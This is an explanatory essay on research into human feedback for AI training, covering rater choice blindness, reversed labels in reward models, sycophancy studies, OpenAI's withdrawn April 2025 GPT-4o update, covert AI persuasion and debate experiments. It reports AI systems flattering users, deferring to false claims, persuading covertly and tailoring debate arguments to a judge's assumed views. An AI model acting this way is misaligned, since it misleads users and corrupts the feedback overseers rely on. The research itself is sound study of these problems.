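Choice blindness is the failure to notice that one's stated choice has been replaced. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment on it, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while holding its photograph. In three of 15 trials, a card trick left them holding the face they had rejected. They missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and some gave reasons that were true only of the rejected face. The effect doesn't depend on conversation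 or moral language, so it isn't one of the problems that Irving and Askell thought might appear only in realistic discussion.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the same trick on the kind of comparison that raters make for RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 prompts and picked the better of two AI replies to each. After each of ten of these choices, they saw a new page with a single reply under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked for a reason. In four of the ten cases, the page showed the reply they had rejected.

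People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. The objections came from 11 people, and the other 39 objected to none of their four swaps. One prompt was a question about why people call Lucifer the morning star. A participant picked a reply that traced the name to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant saw a reply that described Lucifer itself as a planet, and praised it for "specific and accurate information".

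The written reasons were more varied than you would expect from the 91%. Language models sorted the reasons by the reply each seemed to describe, and Wu checked the results.

| What the written reason matched | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The person said that this was not their choice | 18 | 9% |
| The reply they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The reply on the screen, which they had rejected | 42 | 21% |
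| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 71 | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the reasons people gave clearly supported the rejected reply. In more than a third of cases, people explained their original choice while looking at the reply they had rejected, so that choice still influenced them. Some may have suspected a swap without saying so. After including answers to a final questionnaire, Wu found that 40% of participants had shown some awareness of the swaps.

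### What an undetected swap shows

Wu treats the result as a challenge to the assumption that raters have stable preferences. But raters with stable preferences can still miss a swap. After reading dozens of similar replies, they may not remember which one they picked, or may trust the page more than their memory. The page with the swapped reply never showed both options together, and people might have made the same choice again if it had. To find out, Wu would have had to repeat the comparisons, as the kidney surveys did.

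The swap may also change the preference. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people in such experiments can come to like the rejected option more within seconds of the swap. If a person then chose differently, that would be an effect of the swap and weak evidence about how firm their first choice was.

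People also had little reason to care about most of the texts, which came from a public collection of general conversations with an AI assistant. Wu's participants agreed with the collection's existing labels only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Many of the pairs must have been close, or the participants were not reading carefully.

People notice more often when the altered answer is about their own moral views. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated current controversies, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight terrorism. The participants then read some of their answers aloud and explained them. Two statements now meant the opposite of what the participants had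 rated, because a slip of paper carrying the original wording had stuck to the back of the clipboard.

Participants noticed at the time in 34% of cases for principles and 49% for current issues. Including those who said afterwards that something had felt wrong, the figures were 44% and 50%. People with stronger views noticed more often, but even answers at the ends of the scale went uncorrected 31% of the time. Over half of participants (53%) argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original answer in at least one of their two cases.

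The comparison with Wu's 9% is rough, since Hall and colleagues' participants spoke to an experimenter, who repeated each altered view back to them, but it doesn't support the idea that people are especially prone to choice blindness about contested values. Hall and colleagues were also reluctant to conclude that people who miss a reversal had no real attitude, a conclusion that would imply half of Swedes had no opinion on the most visible moral issues of the day.

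### Reversed labels and the reward model

Wu's swaps came after people had chosen, so they would not have reversed any label in a training set. But other errors do reverse labels, and Wu mentions one in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of ratings. Nobody found it until months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred reply in nearly half the examples. The swap experiment suggests that asking raters to explain their recorded choices would expose few such mistakes.

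Wu tested how much reversed labels harm reward models by training them on about 160,000 comparisons, with some labels reversed at random. One model had 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and the other had two billion. Wu measured the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies in a separate test set. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the smaller model's margin, and reversing 32.6% halved the larger model's.

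Pairwise accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, hardly changed. It is the share of test pairs in which the model gives the preferred reply the higher score. The Bradley–Terry formula explains why it is so insensitive. Suppose people choose reply A over reply B with probability p, and a share s of all labels is then reversed at random. The share of labels favouring A becomes

p′ = (1 − s)p + s(1 − p)

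If p is above one half, p′ stays above one half as long as s is below 50%. The model therefore learns a smaller gap but still ranks A first. The second and third columns of the table apply the formula to a pair where people choose A 90% of the time. The last column gives Wu's measurements for the smaller model.

| Labels reversed | Labels favouring A | Gap between the scores | Measured fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
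|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | – |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 |

By this calculation, reversing about 19% of the labels halves the gap for such a pair, and for closer pairs, halving the gap takes up to 25%. One of Wu's two results is below this range and the other is above it.

A halved margin may not matter much, because the replies keep their order if every margin is halved. In RLHF, this has the same effect as doubling the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, and engineers can adjust that penalty.

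Reversals in the order are more worrying, and they too can occur with little change in accuracy. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model ranked about 11% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, because about 6% of pairs went from correct to wrong and about 5% went from wrong to correct.

Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the picks improved on a random choice, and with 50% reversed they were no better than random. That reward model still gave its picks higher scores when it had more replies to choose from, so its scores did not reveal the problem. The test somewhat favours the reward model trained on the original labels, because Wu used it to measure the quality of every model's picks, including its own.

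Using language models as raters would bring other problems. Wu had 15 of them compare replies, then calmly told each one that it had preferred the reply it had rejected. Nine of them accepted this false claim no more than 1.5% of the time. In another test, Wu described their choice correctly but said the other reply was much better and asked them to reconsider. Among the 13 models with usable results, the median model gave in 91% of the time. Such deference is a form of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or validate the user whether or not that is warranted. AI systems often behave this way towards the people who rate them.

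### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 Americans, on what happens when people ask an AI about a quarrel. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either defended or criticised the poster's behaviour. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

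Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how much they had been in the right, how willing they were to repair the relationship, and how good the AI's advice was. Repair meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing their own behaviour. The table gives the estimated difference, in points, between participants who received approval and those who received disapproval.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair | Quality of the advice |
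|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

People also trusted the approving AI more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. When they wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who received disapproval. Telling people that the reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but did not significantly reduce its effect on their judgement.

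These differences don't show how much harm the approval did by itself, because the comparison AI was not neutral. Under the live-chat instructions, which appear in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Approval may have made people more stubborn, disapproval may have made them more apologetic, or both may have happened. Nobody had established who was at fault in the live chats, so the second chatbot must have condemned some people who had done nothing wrong. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a neutral comparison, and they found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval.

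*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, who measured whether people felt in the right and were willing to apologise. But it suggests that some of the difference Cheng and colleagues found came from the disapproving replies.

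The finding about quality matters most for training. Participants rated the advice after it had influenced how they saw the dispute. Someone who has become more certain they were right has more reason to think well of advice that told them so. A high rating may therefore partly reflect the AI's influence.

### Accuracy and approval

An AI that never flatters may be less pleasant to talk to, so users may rate it lower for its manner. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one language model. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and stay respectful. Two sycophantic versions were told to support the user, one mildly and one strongly, and a baseline version had no special instructions.

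They first tested all four versions on factual questions, with a simulated user pressing for a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the baseline 60%, the mildly sycophantic version 45% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. Without pressure, on a different set of questions, all four scored between 53% and 54%, so the instructions had not affected the model's factual knowledge.

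In another test, which needed no answer key, they described 1,591 conflicts to the AI twice, once from each side, and counted how often it cleared both people of blame. The objective version did so in 19% of cases, the baseline in 25% and the strongly sycophantic version in 63%. The rate more than tripled between the objective and strongly sycophantic instructions, and the fact that some conflicts are nobody's fault can't explain that increase.

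Then 200 people each discussed three policies with one version: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. It also scored lower than the baseline for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the baseline, which already agreed with users a great deal.

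Naveed and Fain call this an accuracy–approval gap, but accuracy and approval were measured in different tasks. Nobody in the policy discussions rejected a correct answer in favour of a wrong one, and whether to adopt a four-day week is partly a question of contested values. People rated the objective version lower either because it disagreed with them or because of how it disagreed, and the study could not separate the two.

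Cheng and colleagues' first experiment varied tone and approval independently. Telling people they were right raised their quality ratings, while a warm, informal tone did not significantly change them. This is some evidence that, at least in personal disputes, approval affects people's ratings more than tone does.

### Wanting support

One reply to these findings is that people are entitled to want support. Somebody who has just quarrelled with a friend may want comfort, and a comforting response gives them that. On this view, the high rating is an accurate report of a real preference, and a researcher who calls it an error is substituting their own idea of what advice is for.

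Ibrahim and colleagues' results partly support this. They had 500 people talk to three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, then asked which they would most want to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. These people tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging AI more often cited objective advice. Participants in another of the studies seem to have understood what the sycophantic AI offered, since they found it more caring and affirming than the neutral one but no better for information.

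Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study often described the approving AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it was only echoing them. A person who wants an outside opinion and only hears their own view repeated has been misled, but may rate the reply as highly as a person who wants comfort and gets it. The rating would be easier to interpret if researchers asked separately whether a reply was comforting and whether it was a fair assessment.

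Users' preferences about AI advice also affect people who never see the advice. For example, a friend the user has quarrelled with may not get an apology they would otherwise have received, and the user's ratings don't measure that.

The user's interests may also change over time. In Ibrahim and colleagues' longest study, 1,364 people either talked to one of the three AIs about personal matters every other day for three weeks or used none. Those with the sycophantic AI felt increasingly understood by it, and by the end they were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral group was (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with them. The difference is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. But a rating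 at the end of each conversation would miss this downside, since people rated those conversations as helpful and felt better after them.

A single approval score therefore combines a preference for comfort with a judgement about advice, and a reward model trained on that score can't separate the two. This doesn't make it wrong to want support.

### The GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

OpenAI trained a widely used system partly on such scores. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

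Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

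Automated tests before release generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

User approval was thus part of both the training and the test. A bias towards agreeable replies would raise the score in both, so the trial was not an independent check on the training. The testers who had doubts judged the model's behaviour against OpenAI's written principles, and their evidence did not depend on whether they had enjoyed the conversation.

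The thumbs-up also comes from a user who may be judging praise of their own idea, whereas hired raters usually judge replies to somebody else's request.

The case can't show how much of the problem came from the buttons, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that separated them. GPT-4o was also sycophantic before the update. The approving replies in Cheng and colleagues' imagined disputes came from a version dated November 2024, five months earlier. OpenAI still regards the buttons as useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

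### Persuasion and the opinion being measured

Flattery tends to leave people more certain of what they already thought, but an AI can also argue them out of it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared a covert and an open way of doing this on the subject of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. They built a chatbot service, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups for another eight weeks.

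For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's earlier view whenever there was a natural opening, such as a question about jobs. The other two groups used an ordinary version. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
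|---|---|---|
| Shift in views (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical length of the argument | 54 words per conversation that mentioned it | 212 words |

The covert estimate of 1 percentage point has a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7, so the effect could be zero. The covert chatbot had few opportunities to raise the subject and did so in only about 3.4% of conversations. 40% of its users never saw it do so, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. Lack of exposure does not fully explain the small effect, because Velez and colleagues estimated that the people the chatbot did reach shifted by only about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

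This is reassuring about everyday chatbot use, but less so about collecting feedback. A rating study often resembles the open conversation, since participants are paid to discuss a chosen subject at length and then give their judgement. PRISM asked participants to discuss controversial subjects, and Naveed and Fain assigned their own participants policies to discuss.

If an AI argues for one side, the answer a person gives afterwards reflects both their earlier view and the effect of the conversation. Suppose half of a group supports a policy, and a conversation can shift support by 21 points in either direction. Support would be 71% after a chatbot argues for the policy and 29% after it argues against. Researchers who saw only one of these figures might train a system to treat it as what people want, even though the chatbot had shifted it by 21 points.

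Velez and colleagues could measure the effect because they asked the same questions before and after the conversation and had a randomly chosen comparison group. A before-and-after design is not enough by itself. Naveed and Fain's participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, and how often they did so did not differ significantly between the four versions of the AI. The study had no group that answered twice without a discussion in between, so the changes could come from discussing the subject at all or from ordinary wavering.

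Measuring views again after a delay helps to separate passing effects from lasting ones. Earlier in their project, Velez and colleagues had some users discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Users' views shifted by 0.17 standard deviations at first, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that in a study of voters led by Lin, about a third of the initial shift remained after some weeks. Answers given straight after a conversation can therefore overstate its lasting effect. A lasting shift may still be an improvement if the person learned something true, but measuring views later cannot show whether they did, however long the delay.

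People's approval of a chatbot is also a poor guide to how much it has influenced them. Users rated the openly persuasive chatbot as far more biased than the one that talked about autumn, yet it changed many of their minds. When Velez and colleagues generated covert and open replies to the same opening messages, an existing reward model scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training on approval may therefore discourage an AI from arguing openly against its users, but it does not discourage it from influencing them while agreeing with them.

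Having someone else rate the conversation removes one of these problems. A person who reads the transcript of another user's quarrel has not been flattered and has no stake in who was right. But they can still be persuaded by what they read, and they know less than the user about what happened and what kind of help the user wanted.

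## Experiments in which judges hear arguments before deciding

Someone who hears only one side of an argument may not notice what it leaves out. In a debate, an opposing adviser has a reason to point out those omissions. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Researchers have since tested it with human judges, but almost always on questions with known answers.

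### How debate and consultancy work

The two advisers in a debate take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In training, both advisers are AI systems, often copies of the same one, which practise against each other and learn from the judge's verdicts.

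*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* illustrates this with a choice of holiday. One adviser recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska adviser objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali adviser replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the Alaska adviser has no answer, Bali wins. The judge can decide by following this exchange, without having thought of the passport independently. The advisers also don't need to discuss every consideration, because if a skilled debater chose the passport as the best objection to Bali and it failed, weaker objections would probably have failed too.

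The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, an honest adviser has an advantage, and judges can reach correct answers they could not have found alone.

Consultancy has only one adviser. Researchers assign the adviser an answer to argue for, which is correct half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the adviser will be right 50% of the time. The judge asks questions and decides after a few rounds. Researchers use consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF, where a person also judges an AI system's output without hearing from an opponent.

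Debate might amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses, as Irving and Askell conjecture, because training rewards advisers for persuading the judge. An adviser who points out the judge's bias wins only if the judge is willing to correct it. Otherwise, the opponent wins by appealing to the bias.

### Early experiments with people

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 in which people played every role. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a tricky physics question, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts, while the other defended a wrong answer by any means. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

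Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when very able and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended to misunderstand them or changed the subject. The researchers then made each round focus on a single disputed claim from the previous round. Dishonest debaters exploited ambiguous wording instead, claiming to have meant whatever suited them at the time. To prevent this, the researchers let each debater question several copies of the opponent that couldn't confer, so that a debater with no settled meaning would give conflicting answers. With human debaters, they approximated this with teams of two. They had not solved the problem of arguments so large that the honest debater knows there is a mistake somewhere but can't find it.

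Barnes and colleagues also had trouble with several questions when they found a reasonable case for a different answer. They wanted questions with one clearly right answer, which is sensible for testing whether the honest side wins but excludes questions on which informed people disagree.

Most later experiments used reading comprehension. The judge has to answer a question about a story they can't see, while the debaters can read it and show the judge verified quotations. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers recalls hiring half of New York University's debate team to argue in these experiments.

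The results were mixed. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped judges more, and that non-expert people judging them were up to 88% accurate. More capable consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often even though the consultants still argued for the wrong answer half the time.

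Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and note that the positive results came from experiments in which the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Without this advantage, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge without a debate. This matters for contested value questions because nobody has a text that contains the answer. A judge who has thought about assisted dying may already know the main arguments on both sides.

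### Disputed claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on contested factual claims. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. One claim was that home-made cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Experts had checked the claims against journal articles.

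The judges first gave an answer and said how confident they were. They then either followed a three-round debate between two copies of GPT-4o or discussed the claim with a single copy acting as a consultant. The debaters and the consultant could cite reference sources, and judges could question them between statements. Afterwards the judges answered again. There were 448 sessions of each kind, lasting about 11 minutes on average.

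| Judges | Procedure | Correct before | Correct after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | +6.9 |
| All | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | −1.4 |
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | +6.9 |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | −7.5 |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | +7.0 |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | +5.0 |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The figures in the paper's abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are debate's advantage over consultancy in final accuracy (71.1 − 55.9, and 69.0 − 64.3 before rounding), not gains from the starting point. The advantage among sceptics was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). A caption in the paper gives p < 0.01 for it, but with about 220 sessions per procedure, chance could easily produce a gap this small. It is also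 uncertain whether debate's advantage differs between the two groups (p = 0.13).

In consultancy, a single adviser could easily mislead judges. Judges switched to the right answer 75% of the time when a consultant argued against their wrong one, and abandoned a right answer 51% of the time when a consultant argued against it. Consultants were therefore more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, but more judges in these sessions started out right than wrong, so they lost 71 right answers and gained 62.

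Mainstream judges were especially easy to mislead. When the consultant opposed a right answer, they gave it up 61% of the time, compared with 39% for sceptics. Sceptics may have trusted the consultant less. When the consultant supported a wrong answer, sceptics still moved away from it 28% of the time, compared with 9% for mainstream judges.

A second adviser seems to have helped mainly by keeping judges who were already right from being persuaded otherwise. Among judges who began at least 70% confident, 13% of those who were right switched to a wrong answer after a debate, compared with 27% after consultancy. Of those who were wrong, 33% corrected themselves after a debate and 42% after consultancy, but this difference was not significant.

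Judges also had a better sense of how likely they were to be right after a debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average of

(confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and somebody who always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy their confidence was less informative than a constant 50% would have been.

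The study is weaker evidence about bias than its design suggests. Sceptics started only two to four points less accurate than mainstream judges, so their general beliefs about COVID-19 had little effect on how well they judged these claims. Testing whether debate corrects a strong bias would require questions on which the biased group starts out much less accurate.

### Unfamiliar claims and groups of judges

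In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported 507 human judgements from five experiments on scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. Participants first chose between two general beliefs, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. About half chose the false belief. They then chose between two specific statements, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only supported research and lost interest when such flights proved unworkable. The false statement fitted the false general belief.

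In the main experiment, 92 people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about the specific statements and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Nineteen people switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Another 80 people questioned a consultant. Their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after), but their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

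People who started with the false general belief improved most after a debate, from 20% to 44%, while those with the true belief improved from 62% to 70%. This is better evidence than the COVID-19 study provides that debate can correct a mistaken starting point. However, these were weak beliefs about unfamiliar subjects, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and few people would probably feel disloyal to their side for changing their minds about them.

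The final accuracy of 57.6% is also modest. That is 53 right answers out of 92, where guessing would average 46 and would miss that average by at least as much, in either direction, about one time in six. The debate group had started ten points below the consultancy group, so some of its improvement may have been recovery from an unlucky start. The nine-point gap between the groups at the end could also be due to chance.

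Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same subject. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over, because accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% afterwards. But the test comparing 58.4% with guessing gave p = 1.0, so the experiment provides no good evidence that it did. The p-value is so high partly because they corrected for running many tests. Even without that correction, guessing would give a result at least this far from 50% about one time in seven.

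The highest human accuracy came from combining judges. After the experiments, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. With majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. With weighted voting, which counts each vote in proportion to the person's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028 for both). For example, one person who is 80% confident can outvote two who are 30% and 40% confident. After the debate, weighted voting was right in only two more groups than majority voting. Discussing the debate in small groups before answering again did not improve accuracy.

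Voting helps only when individuals are right more often than not. If three people are each right with probability p, independently of one another, their majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.576, this gives about 61%. For p = 0.4, it gives about 35%, so voting lowers accuracy when judges tend towards the wrong answer. Voting also does little to correct a bias that the judges share. When a question has no right answer to score against, a majority vote only shows what most judges favour, and weighting it by confidence gives more influence to whichever side is more confident.

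Results with AI judges were mixed. Without any implanted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues also told AI judges to hold a true or false general belief. In one set of panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, debate increased the accuracy of judges with the true belief from 91% to 97% and reduced the accuracy of judges with the false one from 11% to 4%. This resembles the amplification that Irving and Askell feared, though the judges may have been following their instruction to answer from the assigned point of view. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro received the same kind of instruction, its accuracy with a false belief rose from 4% to 20%.

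### When the judge expects the AI to be right

A consultant who is wrong half the time is a poor model of an ordinary AI assistant, which is usually right. People who know the assistant is usually right have good reason to trust it, but they may then miss its mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Confirmation bias*. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, in this case that the AI is probably right.

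In the first study, 192 people each answered four difficult questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could talk to a language model that they knew was right most of the time. When asked directly, the model correctly answered three of each person's four questions. Half the participants first read two arguments written by a language model, one for each possible answer.

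Participants were right 71% of the time after consulting the model, slightly less often than if they had always accepted its answer. Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy (73%, compared with 69% without them), but it made people more cautious. Talking with the model multiplied the odds they gave to its answer by about three if they had read both arguments, and by about five if they had not. People were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong when they had read both arguments. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis, so the result needs confirmation.

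Their second study gave people much more time. The 106 participants, all freelancers hired online, answered 48 questions on the same subjects. For each one, they read an answer written by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it on the internet. Half also received a list of things to check, written by the same AI. The list didn't help, as participants who had it got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for the others. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them, even when those answers were wrong.

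People therefore spent up to 16 hours checking an AI and did no better than if they had trusted it throughout. They had access to sources, and nobody was flattering them or appealing to their politics, so this kind of failure can happen without group loyalty or loaded language. Their initial trust is also hard to call a mistake, since the AI was right three times out of four. Nobody can work out a similar success rate for a contested value question, so judges can't know how much to defer.

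### Debates on moral questions

According to Carro and colleagues, only one debate experiment has used questions without correct answers, and it was their own. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used AI debaters and an AI judge, with no human participants.

The study used 145 moral dilemmas and disputed opinions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The researchers selected these from 300 questions by asking four language models for their views several times, in different words, and dropping every question on which any model was inconsistent. The models then debated one another, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

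Before some of the debates, one model could choose which side to defend after reading a description of an imaginary judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's earlier answer. Models often switched to the side that this judge would favour, but rarely switched when they had no description. The real judge was told to be objective, so the study doesn't show whether this strategy would have worked.

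The debaters won more often when they defended the view they had expressed earlier. Carro and colleagues interpret this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may have shared many of the debaters' views, since language models learn from similar material. If so, the debaters would have won more often with those views even if they had argued no better. The judge did tend to pick the same side of a question whichever models were debating, and its choices matched about 85% of the time in debates where both sides spoke at once.

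That consistency is also hard to interpret, because the judge may have kept to its earlier opinion, or one side may have had better arguments regardless of who presented them. To tell which, the researchers would have needed to ask for the judge's opinion before the debates.

When the researchers asked another model, GPT-5, to compare individual arguments, it tended to rate those that contradicted the debater's earlier view as clearer and more relevant. The arguments that won debates were not the ones rated highest for quality. Without known correct answers, the researchers could not say whether debate wins or quality ratings were the better guide.

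### What a better verdict could mean

The experiments on COVID-19 and scientific subjects score verdicts against an answer key. For this reason, Carro and colleagues left out value questions in 2026. They noted that such questions could show whether a debate changes people's beliefs, but a change would not necessarily mean better judgement.

Suppose 100 people hear two debaters, one more skilled than the other, before judging whether the law should let doctors help a patient die.

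| Situation | Judges who say yes | Chance that two judges disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Before any debate | 60% | 48% |
| The more skilled debater argues for yes | 75% | 37.5% |
| The more skilled debater argues for no | 45% | 49.5% |

The debater persuades 15 people in either direction. Agreement among the judges increases when the debater argues for yes and falls slightly when the debater argues for no. If the question were whether cloth masks work as well as surgical ones, researchers could check which debate had left the judges more accurate. For assisted dying, they can measure persuasion and agreement, but they can't determine from either which verdict is better. Running the debate both ways and averaging the results removes the effect of the debater's skill and gives 60% again. But it would also make the debates seem useless, even if the judges had learned a great deal from them.

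A verdict on a value question can still improve in some ways researchers can check. Many moral disagreements rest partly on facts, such as which patients would qualify under a proposed assisted dying law or what happened in countries that passed a similar one. The COVID-19 study gives some reason to hope that debate would make judges more accurate about such facts. But judges who agree on every fact may still differ on how to weigh a patient's freedom against the risk that some people would feel pressured to die.

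A verdict can also become less dependent on things the judge considers irrelevant, such as speaking order. In the 2025 debates by Carro and colleagues, when the debaters spoke in turn, the judge significantly favoured whoever spoke second in five of the six pairings of models. Researchers can detect this bias without knowing the correct answers, as with the names on the résumés in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. They could test human judges for it by swapping the speaking order, or test for the effect of a debater's skill by having the same debater argue each side to different people.

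For personal decisions, a better verdict could be one that fits the judge's own values. In another version of the holiday debate, one adviser objects that Bali is too hot and the other replies that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. The reply is a good argument because the holiday is for that traveller. Laws apply even to people who don't share the judge's values, so a verdict on a law has to do more than suit the judge. Irving and Askell also expected some moral disagreements to remain after unlimited reflection. If they were right, a debate that brought every judge to the same answer might have done so by exploiting their weaknesses.

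The assumption that lies are easy to refute is of little use here. An opponent can defeat a debater who misquotes a story by producing the correct quotation, but no quotation can show that a judge is wrong to put a patient's freedom first. A debater's best strategy may be to work out what the judge already values and appeal to that, much as the models in the 2025 study did when they switched sides. This could help the judge apply their own principles, or it could be flattery, and the verdict would look the same either way.

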